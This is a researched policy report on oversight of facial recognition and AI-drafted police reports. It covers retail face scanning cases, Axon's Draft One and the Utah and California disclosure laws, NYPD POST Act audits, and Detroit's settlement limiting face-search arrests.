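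Officers can also evade stricter bans by having other agencies run searches. The Washington Post found that officers in Austin and San Francisco had asked neighbouring agencies to do this despite their cities' bans. Austin rewrote its policy after the newspaper's report. Milwaukee's directive covers any use of the technology, but the department started logging its searches only in 2024, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether an officer had informally asked a colleague in the next county to run one.

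### Facial recognition in shops

Shops usually scan faces live. A camera photographs everyone who comes in, and software compares each face with a watchlist of suspected offenders and alerts staff to any match. Nobody has committed a crime when the search takes place, and a shop assistant may have only seconds to decide what to do.

Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 complaint. In less than a week, it generated more than 900 alerts for one person at more than 130 stores across the United States. No one could have made those visits, so a basic check of the alerts would have exposed the problem. Many of the watchlist photos were poor, including some that employees had taken on their phones. Staff at one store stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. The FTC also alleged that the system was more likely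 to be wrong in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

Besides the five-year ban, the settlement required Rite Aid to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. If the company used such a system again, it would have to test and monitor it, and shut it down if it could not control the risks to customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said that it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had ended it before the investigation began. The company closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban ended.

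In 2025, two regulators applying general privacy law reached opposite conclusions about facial recognition in shops. Australia's Privacy Commissioner found that the retailer Kmart had acted unlawfully when it scanned the faces of everyone who entered 28 of its stores between 2020 and 2022. Kmart was trying to catch people who returned goods fraudulently. It had not told shoppers or asked for their consent, and the Commissioner considered the scanning disproportionate to the problem.

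New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner judged the safeguards adequate in a 2024 trial by the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island. The 25 supermarkets put up signs and limited their watchlists to people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, such as by attacking staff. They kept children off the lists and did not share the lists with one another. The system deleted almost all other faces within a minute, and two trained employees had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it. The system made about 226 million scans, many of the same people, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. The company's evaluators estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16%.

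Staff at a Rotorua store mistook a Māori woman for a thief it had banned, although two people were supposed to check the match. The company blamed human error. During the trial, it raised the similarity score needed to trigger an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner remained concerned about accuracy for Māori and Pacific people, because developers had built the software overseas without training it on New Zealand's population.

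The trial shows that a shop can run such a system with serious safeguards and without a law specific to facial recognition. It is weaker evidence that shops will do so without outside scrutiny, because the Commissioner opened his inquiry while the trial was running. The company therefore knew that an outsider with legal powers would examine its alerts, watchlists and errors.

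## AI-written police reports: departments, a vendor and the first disclosure laws

Hundreds of American police departments now have AI software that drafts officers' incident reports, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Prosecutors rely on these reports when they choose charges and negotiate pleas. Nearly all criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so a mistake in a report can count against a defendant without a lawyer ever questioning the officer about it.

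In October 2026, Australia's ABC News described one such mistake by Draft One, the best-known of these tools. Its vendor, Axon, is an American company that also makes Tasers and body cameras. According to the draft, someone with a hidden gun had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera recording she said there were no threats. Police caught the error because they were testing the tool on an old case.

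### How a recording becomes a report

Some report-writing tools interview the officer aloud. The most ambitious ones work from body-camera recordings with no direct involvement from the officer until a draft is ready, according to FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Draft One began as a tool of this second kind. The May 2026 edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

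1. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can ask for a draft.
2. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words.
3. The software suggests details that the transcript may be missing. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
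4. A language model writes the draft and leaves bracketed gaps for facts that nobody said aloud.
5. The officer fills the gaps, corrects the mistakes and types his name under a statement that the report matches his recollection and that he is willing to testify to it.

According to an ACLU (2024) white paper, the transcription can get words wrong or invent them, and the language model can then misstate or invent facts. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The software also uses only sound, so it misses a shove or a nod unless somebody mentions it. Axon advises officers to describe what they see while recording. This gives the software more information, but the draft may then repeat an officer's interpretation as fact.

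Officers can now produce a draft without a recording by dictating or typing what happened. Axon's logs show that the officer supplied text, but Axon does not store the text itself. If the draft contains a false detail, nobody can check whether the officer supplied it or the software added it.

### The safeguards that departments can switch on

Axon leaves several safeguards to each department. A department can require officers to change a minimum amount of the text, or only recommend it. It can rewrite the statement that officers sign. It can also have the software insert obvious errors, which officers must delete before they can submit the report. One example in the March edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) is a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels.

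Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025) reports that Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, said in a webinar announcing the product that most agencies had told the company they wouldn't use the inserted errors. This is unusually good evidence about voluntary conduct, because the safeguard came with the product and Smith had no reason to exaggerate his customers' lack of interest. But he was describing what departments said early on, and some have since switched the setting on.

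The departments that refused may not have lost much. An officer who skims a report will notice the squirrels, but could easily miss a sentence that changes "no threats" to "threats", because it would look normal in a police report. A better test would insert plausible errors and record how many officers missed them, though the department would need a reliable way to remove the errors afterwards.

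The signed statement also has a gap. In one version of the software, officers can copy the draft in pieces of up to 250 characters and don't have to sign until they have copied half of it. Fradella and White report that during a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of the narrative themselves. A low figure could mean that the drafts were good or that officers were not checking them, and a department can't tell which from the finished reports alone.

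### Why the first draft matters in court

Suppose a final report states that a suspect threatened his neighbour, and the recording shows that he did not. If the software wrote the sentence, the officer failed to check it. If the software's draft was correct and the officer changed it, he may have lied. The recording proves the report wrong in both cases, but only the first draft shows whether the false statement came from the software or the officer. Without that draft, an officer accused of lying can blame the software, and an officer who truthfully blames it can't prove he is right.

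The draft also matters when the recording doesn't establish what happened. An officer might add from memory that a man clenched his fists. A defence lawyer who can see that the draft lacked this detail will know to ask about it. If the case reaches testimony months later, the lawyer can also ask whether the officer remembers the fists or only reading the report.

A department could compare saved drafts with final reports to find officers who never change anything and mistakes that the software keeps making. Drafts could also help reveal whether vendors are shaping reports to serve their own interests. In August 2026, Stanley of the ACLU argued in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that vendors could train their software to hide the use of their products or make those products look good. Axon, for example, would benefit if reports described Taser use flatteringly. This argument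 is about incentives and isn't evidence that any company has done this, but outsiders would need a large collection of drafts to find out.

### What public records revealed

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025. It used public records requests to obtain police reports, emails, policies, contracts and software settings, and it also read Axon's manuals. EFF opposes all AI-written police reports, so it is not a neutral source, but much of its evidence comes from the departments and Axon's staff.

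Draft One did not keep the first draft or any later version. Officers at many departments copied the text into a separate records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs recorded when an officer requested a draft or signed the statement, but not what the software had written. The software also could not list all the reports written with it, so an auditor might have had to search the logs officer by officer.

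Police in Lafayette, Indiana, and the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, received similar requests for these reports. The Lafayette police replied that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County office found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. It required a sentence at the end of each report disclosing the use of Draft One, so staff could search for the product's name.

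No state law had required Palm Beach to add the sentence, so the office had adopted an easy, useful safeguard voluntarily, and Lafayette could have done the same. But Palm Beach could only count its AI-assisted reports. If 1% of the 3,000 contained a serious software error that an officer had missed, the search could not have identified those 30 reports.

In Frederick, Colorado, police struggled to find their AI-assisted reports when a journalist asked for them. An Axon representative said the company hadn't expected to need to make them easy to find, then exported the data from its internal records. Axon could therefore see more about the department's use of AI than the department could. After receiving a request for records, an administrator in Frederick wrote to Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them."

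Axon was open with its customers about why it did not keep drafts. A senior product manager said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One with a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type themselves. The comparison is reasonable for an officer's own edits but weaker for the first draft because, as EFF points out, Axon's software wrote it. Keeping only the first draft would also take much less work than keeping every version.

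### Utah and California require disclosure

Utah was the first state to regulate these reports. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI, and it took effect on May 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*. California's governor signed a stricter law, SB 524, on October 10, 2025. Utah's law was already in force by then, although Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* calls California the first state to require disclosure.

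| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | May 7, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Label | A disclaimer in the report | A notice on every page, with the name of the AI program |
| Officer's responsibility | Certifies that the report is accurate | Signs the official report |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept for as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | None required | Identifies who used the AI and the recordings behind the report |
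| Limits on the vendor | None | May not share or sell police data, with some exceptions |

California requires the label to read, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The law firm LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) notes that the requirement applies even if AI wrote only part of the report. A defendant in either state can now learn that an officer used AI, and in California the defendant's lawyer should also be able to find out what the AI wrote.

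The California Legislature's analysis lists the state's public defenders' association as the source of the bill. Police groups opposed it. The head of the Peace Officers Research Association of California, a union lobbying group, told KVPR (2025) that the original version would have made police forces keep every draft, burdening those that were short-staffed and exposing them to lawsuits. He considered the signed version an improvement. Legislators had narrowed the audit trail and limited some duties to the first draft and the official report. They had also specified that an AI draft does not count as the officer's statement, so officers don't have to answer for the software's words as their own.

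The compromise may not cover later AI-written versions of a report. Another analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI". Draft One lets an officer add details or change the length, then generates a new version. If a department keeps only the first version, a mistake that first appeared in the second would look like the officer's own work.

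Utah's law leaves more of the enforcement to the police themselves. Each agency's policy must acknowledge that the agency's head may discipline anyone who breaks the rules, but this penalty is internal, and an outsider without the first draft will have trouble proving that an officer certified a report carelessly. The frog appeared in a Heber City report after the law took effect. A sergeant said the incident taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts, which the certification was supposed to ensure. In January 2026, a Utah legislator introduced a bill to extend the law's requirements beyond generative AI to other AI technology (S.B. 205 in Utah Legislature records).

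### Axon changes its product

When California passed SB 524, EFF saw three ways for Draft One's customers to comply. Axon could change the software, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using Draft One. Axon appears to have changed the software. By March 2026, its user guide had a chapter on an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", although a year earlier the company had been telling police that it deliberately stored no drafts.

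The timing strongly suggests that the law caused the change. Campaigners had criticised the missing drafts since at least 2025, and Axon had defended its design, but the chapter was in place within six months of the governor's signature. Axon had good reason to respond to the law, since it could otherwise lose every customer in the largest American state.

It is harder to tell how well California's departments are complying. Departments may not use the retention feature, and defence lawyers may not know to ask for the drafts. Even with a draft, a lawyer would not have the officer's notes, because Axon does not store them. Researchers could repeat EFF's requests in California and ask each department for the first drafts of 20 labelled reports. They could also ask departments in states without such a law whether they keep drafts. If Axon offers the feature there too, those departments can no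 longer argue that the software prevents them from keeping drafts, and their answers would show how many do so voluntarily.

### Prosecutors who refuse the reports

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. In a memo that EFF quotes, the office said it was concerned about some of the products on the market but hoped that AI-assisted reports would become reliable enough in future.

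When prosecutors refuse AI-written reports, they put outside pressure on the police without a statute. Officers need prosecutors to bring charges, so a refusal could waste their work on a case. A prosecutor can also act much faster than a legislature and reverse the decision when the tools improve. But the prosecutor's office has to know which reports involved AI. A finished report may look the same whether software or an officer drafted it, so without a label or a log, prosecutors must rely on the honesty of the officers they are trying to restrain.

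Other prosecutors have asked for less. Before SB 524, the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose in each report that they had used Draft One. The police in Campbell, a city in that county, started using the tool before Axon's engineers had finished the disclosure feature. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI for reports, the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution in September 2026, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). Police are free to disregard this advice, whereas King County's refusal affects what happens to their cases.

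Prosecutors also have mixed incentives. An unreliable report can ruin a case, so they have reason to want accuracy. But a saved draft may help the defence, and Axon cited prosecutors' offices as one reason it doesn't store drafts. Prosecutors are therefore more likely to insist on accurate reports than on records that help defendants challenge those reports.

### Adopting, testing or waiting

Some departments test the software before buying it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, because it did not save time, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). No law required the trial, so it is a good example of voluntary restraint. Theory predicts this kind of restraint, because wasted time hurts the department itself, while much of the harm from a false statement falls on the defendant.

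The evidence on whether Draft One saves time is mixed, but the better studies are discouraging. Smith, Axon's chief executive, has said that it could free up 25% of an officer's time, and the Heber City sergeant reported saving six to eight hours a week. The criminologist Ian Adams tested this in Manchester, New Hampshire, where only some officers had the software. He timed their reports using time stamps, which are more reliable than officers' own estimates, and found no improvement in speed across 85 officers and 755 reports. If careful checking takes as long as writing, a department that wants to save time has a reason not to insist on careful checking.

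Lafayette's officers had similar complaints about Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses. After seven months, one officer wrote in an email that errors had increased the time needed for a form from 30 seconds to three minutes. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts the officers' emails, which Forbes obtained through a public records request. Axon replied that Lafayette had received early access to an unfinished tool.

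Officers in Mount Holly and Eastampton, New Jersey, use AI to draft incident reports, while other departments in the state are waiting for regulations and proof that it works, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). The departments that are waiting may be careful, short of money or uninterested, so their waiting does not show that they would adopt safeguards if they started using the software.

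A New Jersey legislative committee discussed two bills on police use of AI at a hearing in October 2026. One would have the attorney general study how police use AI and recommend a statewide policy requiring officers to review AI-generated reports for accuracy and completeness. The other covers facial recognition. Janoski (2026), in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*, reports that the sponsors want to understand how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions. That is sensible, but departments can keep adopting the tools in the meantime.

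### Tools that nobody approved

An officer can write a report with AI without using Draft One, by pasting notes into a free chatbot on a personal phone, and the department may never know. In November 2026, retired police lieutenant Lance Handlogten searched for official guidance on this practice, often called shadow AI, and found no statewide police rule about it (Handlogten, 2026, *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*). The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentioned AI once, in a passage about detecting malware.

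Handlogten found internal rules on AI at two state police agencies. The Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications on its devices, and the Illinois State Police forbids staff to enter criminal justice or personal information into public AI systems. Neither rule covers local police. Several states also have guidance on generative AI for state employees, but it was not written for policing. Most local departments therefore have only the rules they write for themselves.

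The two disclosure laws partly fill this gap, although neither targets unapproved tools. Utah requires an agency's policy to identify which generative AI technologies it permits. California's label and retention duties apply to any program an officer uses, including a chatbot on his phone. However, Draft One records that an officer requested a draft, while a department has no such log if he secretly uses a chatbot. It would have to find the text on his phone or persuade him to admit it. Banning the approved tool could increase secret use if officers who dislike paperwork turn to chatbots instead.

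### Axon's ethics board

Axon has also tried to govern itself. In 2018, it set up an ethics board of outside experts to advise it on AI and other new technology. In 2019, the board advised against face matching on body cameras, explaining publicly that the technology was not reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than for others. Axon agreed not to sell this potentially valuable product for the time being, although no law required it to do so.

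In 2022, a majority of the board voted against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion, and Axon paused the project.

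The board could question the company and judge it publicly, which meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability. Its members' only serious sanction was to resign, and the pause suggests that this worked. But they could resign only once, and afterward the company no longer had to persuade them before it returned to face matching.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Around 50 officers took part. They received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches later, so a false match was less likely to lead to a wrongful arrest like those American police have made after face searches. Smith called the trial early field research, not a product launch. He argued that the technology had become much more accurate since 2019 and that testing it outside the United States would help the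 company develop safeguards.

The board's 2019 objection was to the technology as it was then, so the trial did not necessarily contradict its advice. If accuracy was the obstacle, a company could reasonably try again once accuracy had improved. Barry Friedman, a law professor who resigned from the board in 2022, objected that Axon was proceeding without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. An independent evaluation published before the trial could have shown whether the cameras now met the board's standard, but Axon had no legal duty to commission one.

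## Police under oversight laws, court orders and outside inspection

Axon's ethics board could embarrass the company but had no legal power to stop it. Some police forces answer to outsiders who have legal power, such as an inspector general, a judge or a privacy regulator. New York City has the longest public record, because its police have had to publish their rules on surveillance technology since 2021.

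### What New York's disclosure law requires

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the New York City Police Department (NYPD) to publish policies on the surveillance technologies it uses. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys*, each policy must cover ten areas, including what the technology can do, the department's rules for using it, whether officers need a court's permission, how long the department keeps the data and which outside agencies can see it. The public can comment on a draft. An inspector general for the NYPD in the city's Department of Investigation audits compliance every year.

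The Act requires disclosure but does not restrict what police do with a technology. Policies do not need the city council's approval, the department can disregard the comments, and the inspector general can recommend changes but not order them. In Bovens's terms, the department has a forum that can question and judge it, but any consequences have to come from others, such as the council, the courts or the press.

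Public comment led the department to remove one doubtful claim from its draft policy on facial recognition, that the software did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The list of changes in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2021) shows that the department deleted the claim after commenters pointed out that those terms had no standard definition in the industry. This is an odd reason, since modern face matching is a textbook use of machine learning. The final version also described the software's capabilities and the photo collection more fully, but none of these changes affected how detectives ran searches.

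### How the police responded to the audits

The first audit, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), criticised the NYPD for grouping related tools in a way that limited public oversight. When one policy covers several devices, readers may not learn that a particular device exists. The inspector general also thought the policies mostly repeated existing rules. Biometric Update reported that the facial recognition policy largely complied with the Act but gave little information about how police used the technology.

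| Inspector general's report | Main subject | Recommendations | NYPD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | The first set of policies | 15 | Rejected most |
| May 2024 | Newer devices, including two robots | 7 | Accepted five and rejected two |
| December 2024 | Drones | 10 | Accepted or carried out all ten |
| November 2026 | Facial recognition | 17 | Still reviewing the report |

It was unusual for the department to reject most of a report's recommendations. The police responded to 275 recommendations that the inspector general made between 2015 and 2025, fully implementing 159 (58%) and rejecting 47 (17%), according to the inspector general's annual report (OIG-NYPD, 2026). At a hearing in January 2025, Jocelyn Strauber, then head of the Department of Investigation, said that the police often rejected recommendations that went beyond what a law such as the POST Act required.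 She said they also sometimes replied that they had enough expertise of their own or were already doing what she recommended (as summarised in citymeetings.nyc's *Reasons for NYPD's lower agreement rate with DOI recommendations*, 2025).

The Act's wording therefore set a maximum as well as a minimum for what the department did. A department that treats the statute as the full extent of its duty can pass an audit and still reject most of the auditor's recommendations.

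The police were more receptive to oversight recommendations in 2024, according to New York Amsterdam News' *NYPD accepts majority of oversight recommendations* (2025). The two audits that year looked at particular devices, which may have made the recommendations easier to accept. In the first, the inspector general approved of the department's additions to its policies for a patrol robot and for StarChase, a device that tags a fleeing car with a GPS tracker. But the department had covered its robot dog under an existing policy when it should have written a new one, according to an earlier annual report from OIG-NYPD.

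Besides reviewing paperwork, the drone audit compared the department's conduct with its published policy. Pozarycki (2024) reported in *NYPD's eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy* that the police had broken that policy. Because the policy was public, the inspector general could hold the department to a written standard that it had set itself.

The council moved to tighten oversight in April 2025 (Kim, 2025, *NYC Council Seeks to Tighten Oversight of NYPD Surveillance Technologies*), and an amendment to the POST Act became Local Law 56. On February 4, 2026, the department revised its facial recognition policy, citing compliance with the amendment (NYPD, 2026, *Facial Recognition*). The same day, it updated its policies on digital cameras, fingerprint scanners, drone detection and several other technologies. The change in the law led the police to revise many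 policies at once, after they had refused most of the inspector general's 2022 requests. However, the department's list of these documents (NYPD, *POST Act*) still shows that public comment on the facial recognition policy closed on February 25, 2021, almost five years before the latest revision.

The audits also depend on the city filling the inspector general's post. Sussman (2026), in *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*, reported in May that the post was vacant. The Department of Investigation said it had been waiting for a new commissioner, who would make the appointment.

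### Obeying the Act while breaking the policy

In a November 17, 2026 report on facial recognition, the inspector general's office found that the NYPD largely complied with the POST Act but had weak policies and procedures for the technology, with gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the NYPD ran about 26,000 facial recognition searches in 2025, and that about a third of the searches by its Intelligence Division never received the supervisor's review that department policy requires. CaraComp sells face-comparison software and was summarising other news reports, so these figures warrant more caution than the inspector general's broader findings.

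CaraComp also contradicts itself about who ran the 26,000 searches. *Biometrics* attributes them to the Facial Identification Section, a specialist unit that passes matches to detectives, while CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division. *Biometrics* also says that about 8,700 searches skipped the review. That is a third of 26,000, so it can be right only if the Intelligence Division ran all of them. If the Facial Identification Section ran them, the unreviewed searches are a third of some other total, which CaraComp does not give, so the proportion is safer to rely on than the 8,700.

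On these accounts, the department did well against the council's rule and badly against its own.

| Rule | Who wrote it | What the inspector general reportedly found |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy on facial recognition | The city council | The department largely complied |
| Have a colleague check a match and a supervisor approve it before detectives receive it | The police | About a third of the Intelligence Division's searches had no supervisor review |
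| Do not search with a photo of someone else as a stand-in for the suspect | The police | Investigators had used photos of well-known people |

A search with a stand-in photo returns people who look like the celebrity, so any resemblance to the actual suspect is at second hand.

A New Yorker who read only the published policy would have believed that a supervisor approved every match, but this was false for about a third of one unit's searches. Finding this out required access to the search records. Without an audit, publishing the policy would have left the public worse informed on this point than publishing nothing.

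How much the missing reviews mattered depends on how often supervisors reject a match. If they reject one in 50, then for every 1,000 unreviewed matches, detectives received about 20 that a supervisor would have rejected. If supervisors approve every match, skipping the reviews did no harm, because the reviews have no effect. The department could find out by counting the rejections, if supervisors record them.

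The inspector general made 17 recommendations, according to CaraComp. A police spokesperson told The Chief that the department was reviewing the report. So far, the inspection has changed what the public knows. The public will only find out whether supervisors start reviewing the remaining searches if the inspector general checks the records again.

### Searches that the policy did not allow

More than a year earlier, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, had raised concerns about the Intelligence Division. In an August 2025 letter, it alleged that the NYPD was violating the POST Act and getting round its own facial recognition policy, which normally allows searches only of arrest and parole photos, and of other collections only in specific, approved circumstances. In announcing its demand for an investigation, the Legal Aid Society said that a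 unit within the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had found none. It questioned where that unit got its photos and said that the unit had not properly documented its searches.

Legal Aid is an interested party because it represents the people these searches lead to. The later finding that reviews were missing in the same division gives its complaint some support, although a missing signature is a different problem from a forbidden photo collection.

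One case shows how an officer can avoid a rule by asking somebody else to run the search. Police arrested Zuhdi Ahmed, a City University of New York student, over an incident at a protest. According to the Legal Aid Society, New York's fire department had identified him for the police using Clearview AI and driving licence photos. Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reports that the photos that led to him showed him at his high school formal, in a school play and at his graduation. None was an arrest or parole photo. Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case and wrote that "transparency must remain a touchstone, lest fairness be lost."

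The POST Act covers technology "operated by or at the direction of" the police, so it probably applied to a search that firefighters ran at a detective's request. The search became known because a defence lawyer pursued the question in court and a judge described the detective's emails in her ruling. Neither a published policy nor an audit of the NYPD's own search logs would have revealed it.

The case of Trevis Williams suggests that a facial recognition search can follow the rules and still lead to a wrongful arrest. Police arrested him in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told CBS New York that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. Police held him for two days, and his lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after she told them she had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The Chief reports that his lawyers know of seven wrongful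 arrests involving facial recognition in the past five years. That is a minimum, since his lawyers don't represent every defendant in New York and some defendants never learn that police ran a search.

### Records that police released only after lawsuits

Courts have made the NYPD release information that it did not disclose under the POST Act. Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, two groups that want to ban police facial recognition, obtained more than 2,700 NYPD documents through a lawsuit. According to Amnesty International, the documents show that the department stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition in 2015, after finding that the error rate was too high.

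The department once measured its own facial recognition errors and then stopped, which its published policy does not disclose. In November 2023, it revised the policy's section on how the technology might affect some groups more than others, citing major improvements in accuracy. Unless it had started tracking its errors again, it must have been relying on other people's tests, which usually use clearer photographs than detectives have.

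Getting such records can take years. Biometric Update's *Appeals court orders NYPD facial recognition contracts made public* describes a ruling that the department must release those contracts. Jerome Greco, who heads Legal Aid's digital forensics unit, expected them to show the costs and any privacy and security measures in them. Pinto (2026), in *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records Might Land Commissioner Tisch*, describes a dispute in which the department delayed, denied and appealed for so long that the police commissioner risked being held in contempt of court. Unlike the inspector general, a judge can hold officials in contempt, but someone has to pay lawyers for years before a judge will do so.

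### When supervisors check their own officers

The NYPD's safeguard for face searches relies on supervisors approving the work of people they manage. Evidence on the department's street stops, though not about AI, shows how strict such approval tends to be. It compares the department's judgement of its own conduct with an outsider's, which evidence on AI almost never does.

In 2013, a federal judge ruled that the department's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional and appointed a monitor. An officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone. In the first half of 2025, police supervisors judged 99% of stops lawful, while the court's monitor judged 89% lawful.

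A gap of ten percentage points means that out of every 1,000 stops, the supervisors would have objected to 10 and the monitor to 110. Even if the monitor agreed with all ten of the supervisors' objections, the supervisors missed 100 of the 110 unlawful stops, or about 91%. Some of these will have been close calls on which two careful reviewers could disagree, but such disagreements should sometimes make the supervisors the stricter reviewers, and overall they were far more lenient. Unlike the monitor, a supervisor who rejects a stop creates work for herself and trouble for an officer she relies on.

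The monitor also found large differences between the department's specialised units and its ordinary patrol officers, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds*. The specialised units mostly look for suspicious people on their own initiative instead of answering emergency calls. The monitor examined a sample of 603 of their stops for 2025 and found that they missed nearly every benchmark she had set (Lane, 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*).

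| Share the monitor judged lawful, 2025 | Specialised units | Patrol officers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 83% | 94% |
| Frisks | 69% | 83% |
| Searches | 62% | 79% |

The department's internal auditors failed to audit stops by one of these units, the citywide Community Response Team, from March 2023 until March 2026. Reviewers also cannot assess stops that officers never report. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, puts the number of underreported stops at almost 10,000 in a year.

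Both gaps could occur with face searches. An audit of logged searches misses any that an officer ran on a private account or asked another agency to run, and auditors may leave out the unit that most needs an audit. The 91% figure does not apply to face searches, because judging whether two photographs show the same person is a different task from judging reasonable suspicion. Still, it is a reason to give less weight to surveys in which organisations say that a human checks their AI's output.

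More than a decade after the judge's ruling, about one in six stops by specialised units was still unlawful, despite court monitoring. The monitoring may have prevented worse conduct, but its clearest result has been reliable data.

### Detroit's settlement

Detroit's police accepted much more specific rules on facial recognition in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams. They had arrested him in January 2020, outside his home and in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video to an old driving licence photo of him. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked him out even though she had only seen the theft on the same video.

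Under the settlement, police cannot arrest someone based only on a face search, or only on a face search followed by a line-up. Before putting someone the software suggested into a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

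The rule on line-ups closes the loophole in policies like St. Louis's, which could let a witness's choice count as support for the match. Williams's lawyers can also go back to the judge, who can order the police to comply, whereas New York's inspector general can only publish another report.

Detroit police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, 91% less often than in 2023 (which implies about 100 searches that year), according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The drop is the best evidence here that outside pressure changed what officers did, not only what they wrote down.

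The fall in searches cannot all be credited to the settlement. Three people have sued Detroit after its police misidentified them using facial recognition, and the police chief had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after one of the other lawsuits. Comparing 2023 with 2025 doesn't show whether the fall began before the settlement. The number of searches also doesn't show whether officers found independent evidence in the remaining cases, three of which were murders. But with nine cases a year, an outsider could read all the files, which nobody could do with New York's 26,000 searches.

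No one knows how many more crimes, if any, went unsolved because of the drop in searches. The stricter rules hurt some victims if detectives gave up searches that would have produced good leads, but did little harm if they gave up searches of blurry images that rarely produced any. Comparing how often police solved similar crimes in 2023 and 2025 could help answer this, although there were so few searches that the drop could hardly have changed the overall rate.

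### Ways around a law

A law with real restrictions gives police more reason to look for a way around it. In 2022, New Orleans passed an ordinance that let police use facial recognition to look for suspects in certain violent crimes but barred them from using it to watch the public. Police had to send a still image to trained examiners at a state centre and report their searches to the city council.

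In May 2025, the Washington Post revealed that New Orleans police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts for two years. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras that compared passers-by with a watchlist and alerted officers' phones to matches. The alerts played a part in dozens of arrests, some of them for nonviolent crimes, and the police did not include them in their reports to the city council. The police superintendent had paused the alerts the month before the article appeared, while her department reviewed whether they were legal.

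The police were filing reports with the council, so anyone who checked for them would have concluded that the law was working. But the reports covered the process that the ordinance had created, while a private group's cameras were used for what the ordinance forbade. In this case the law moved the conduct out of the council's view more than it changed it.

Police officers in San Francisco, like those in Austin, got around their city's facial recognition ban by having neighbouring agencies run searches. The San Francisco officers did this even though their city's ordinance plainly applied to the results of another agency's search. It covers information that comes from facial recognition as well as the technology itself.

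Police sometimes evaded the bans, but Austin's ban probably still prevented most searches. The Washington Post identified at least 13 searches for Austin's police in about four years and at least five requests from San Francisco's. Miami, which had no ban, logged 2,500 searches over a similar period. The true numbers in Austin and San Francisco may be higher, because officers who break a ban have little reason to record it, and Miami polices a different population. Even so, Austin's true number would have to be nearly 200 times the known one to match Miami's.

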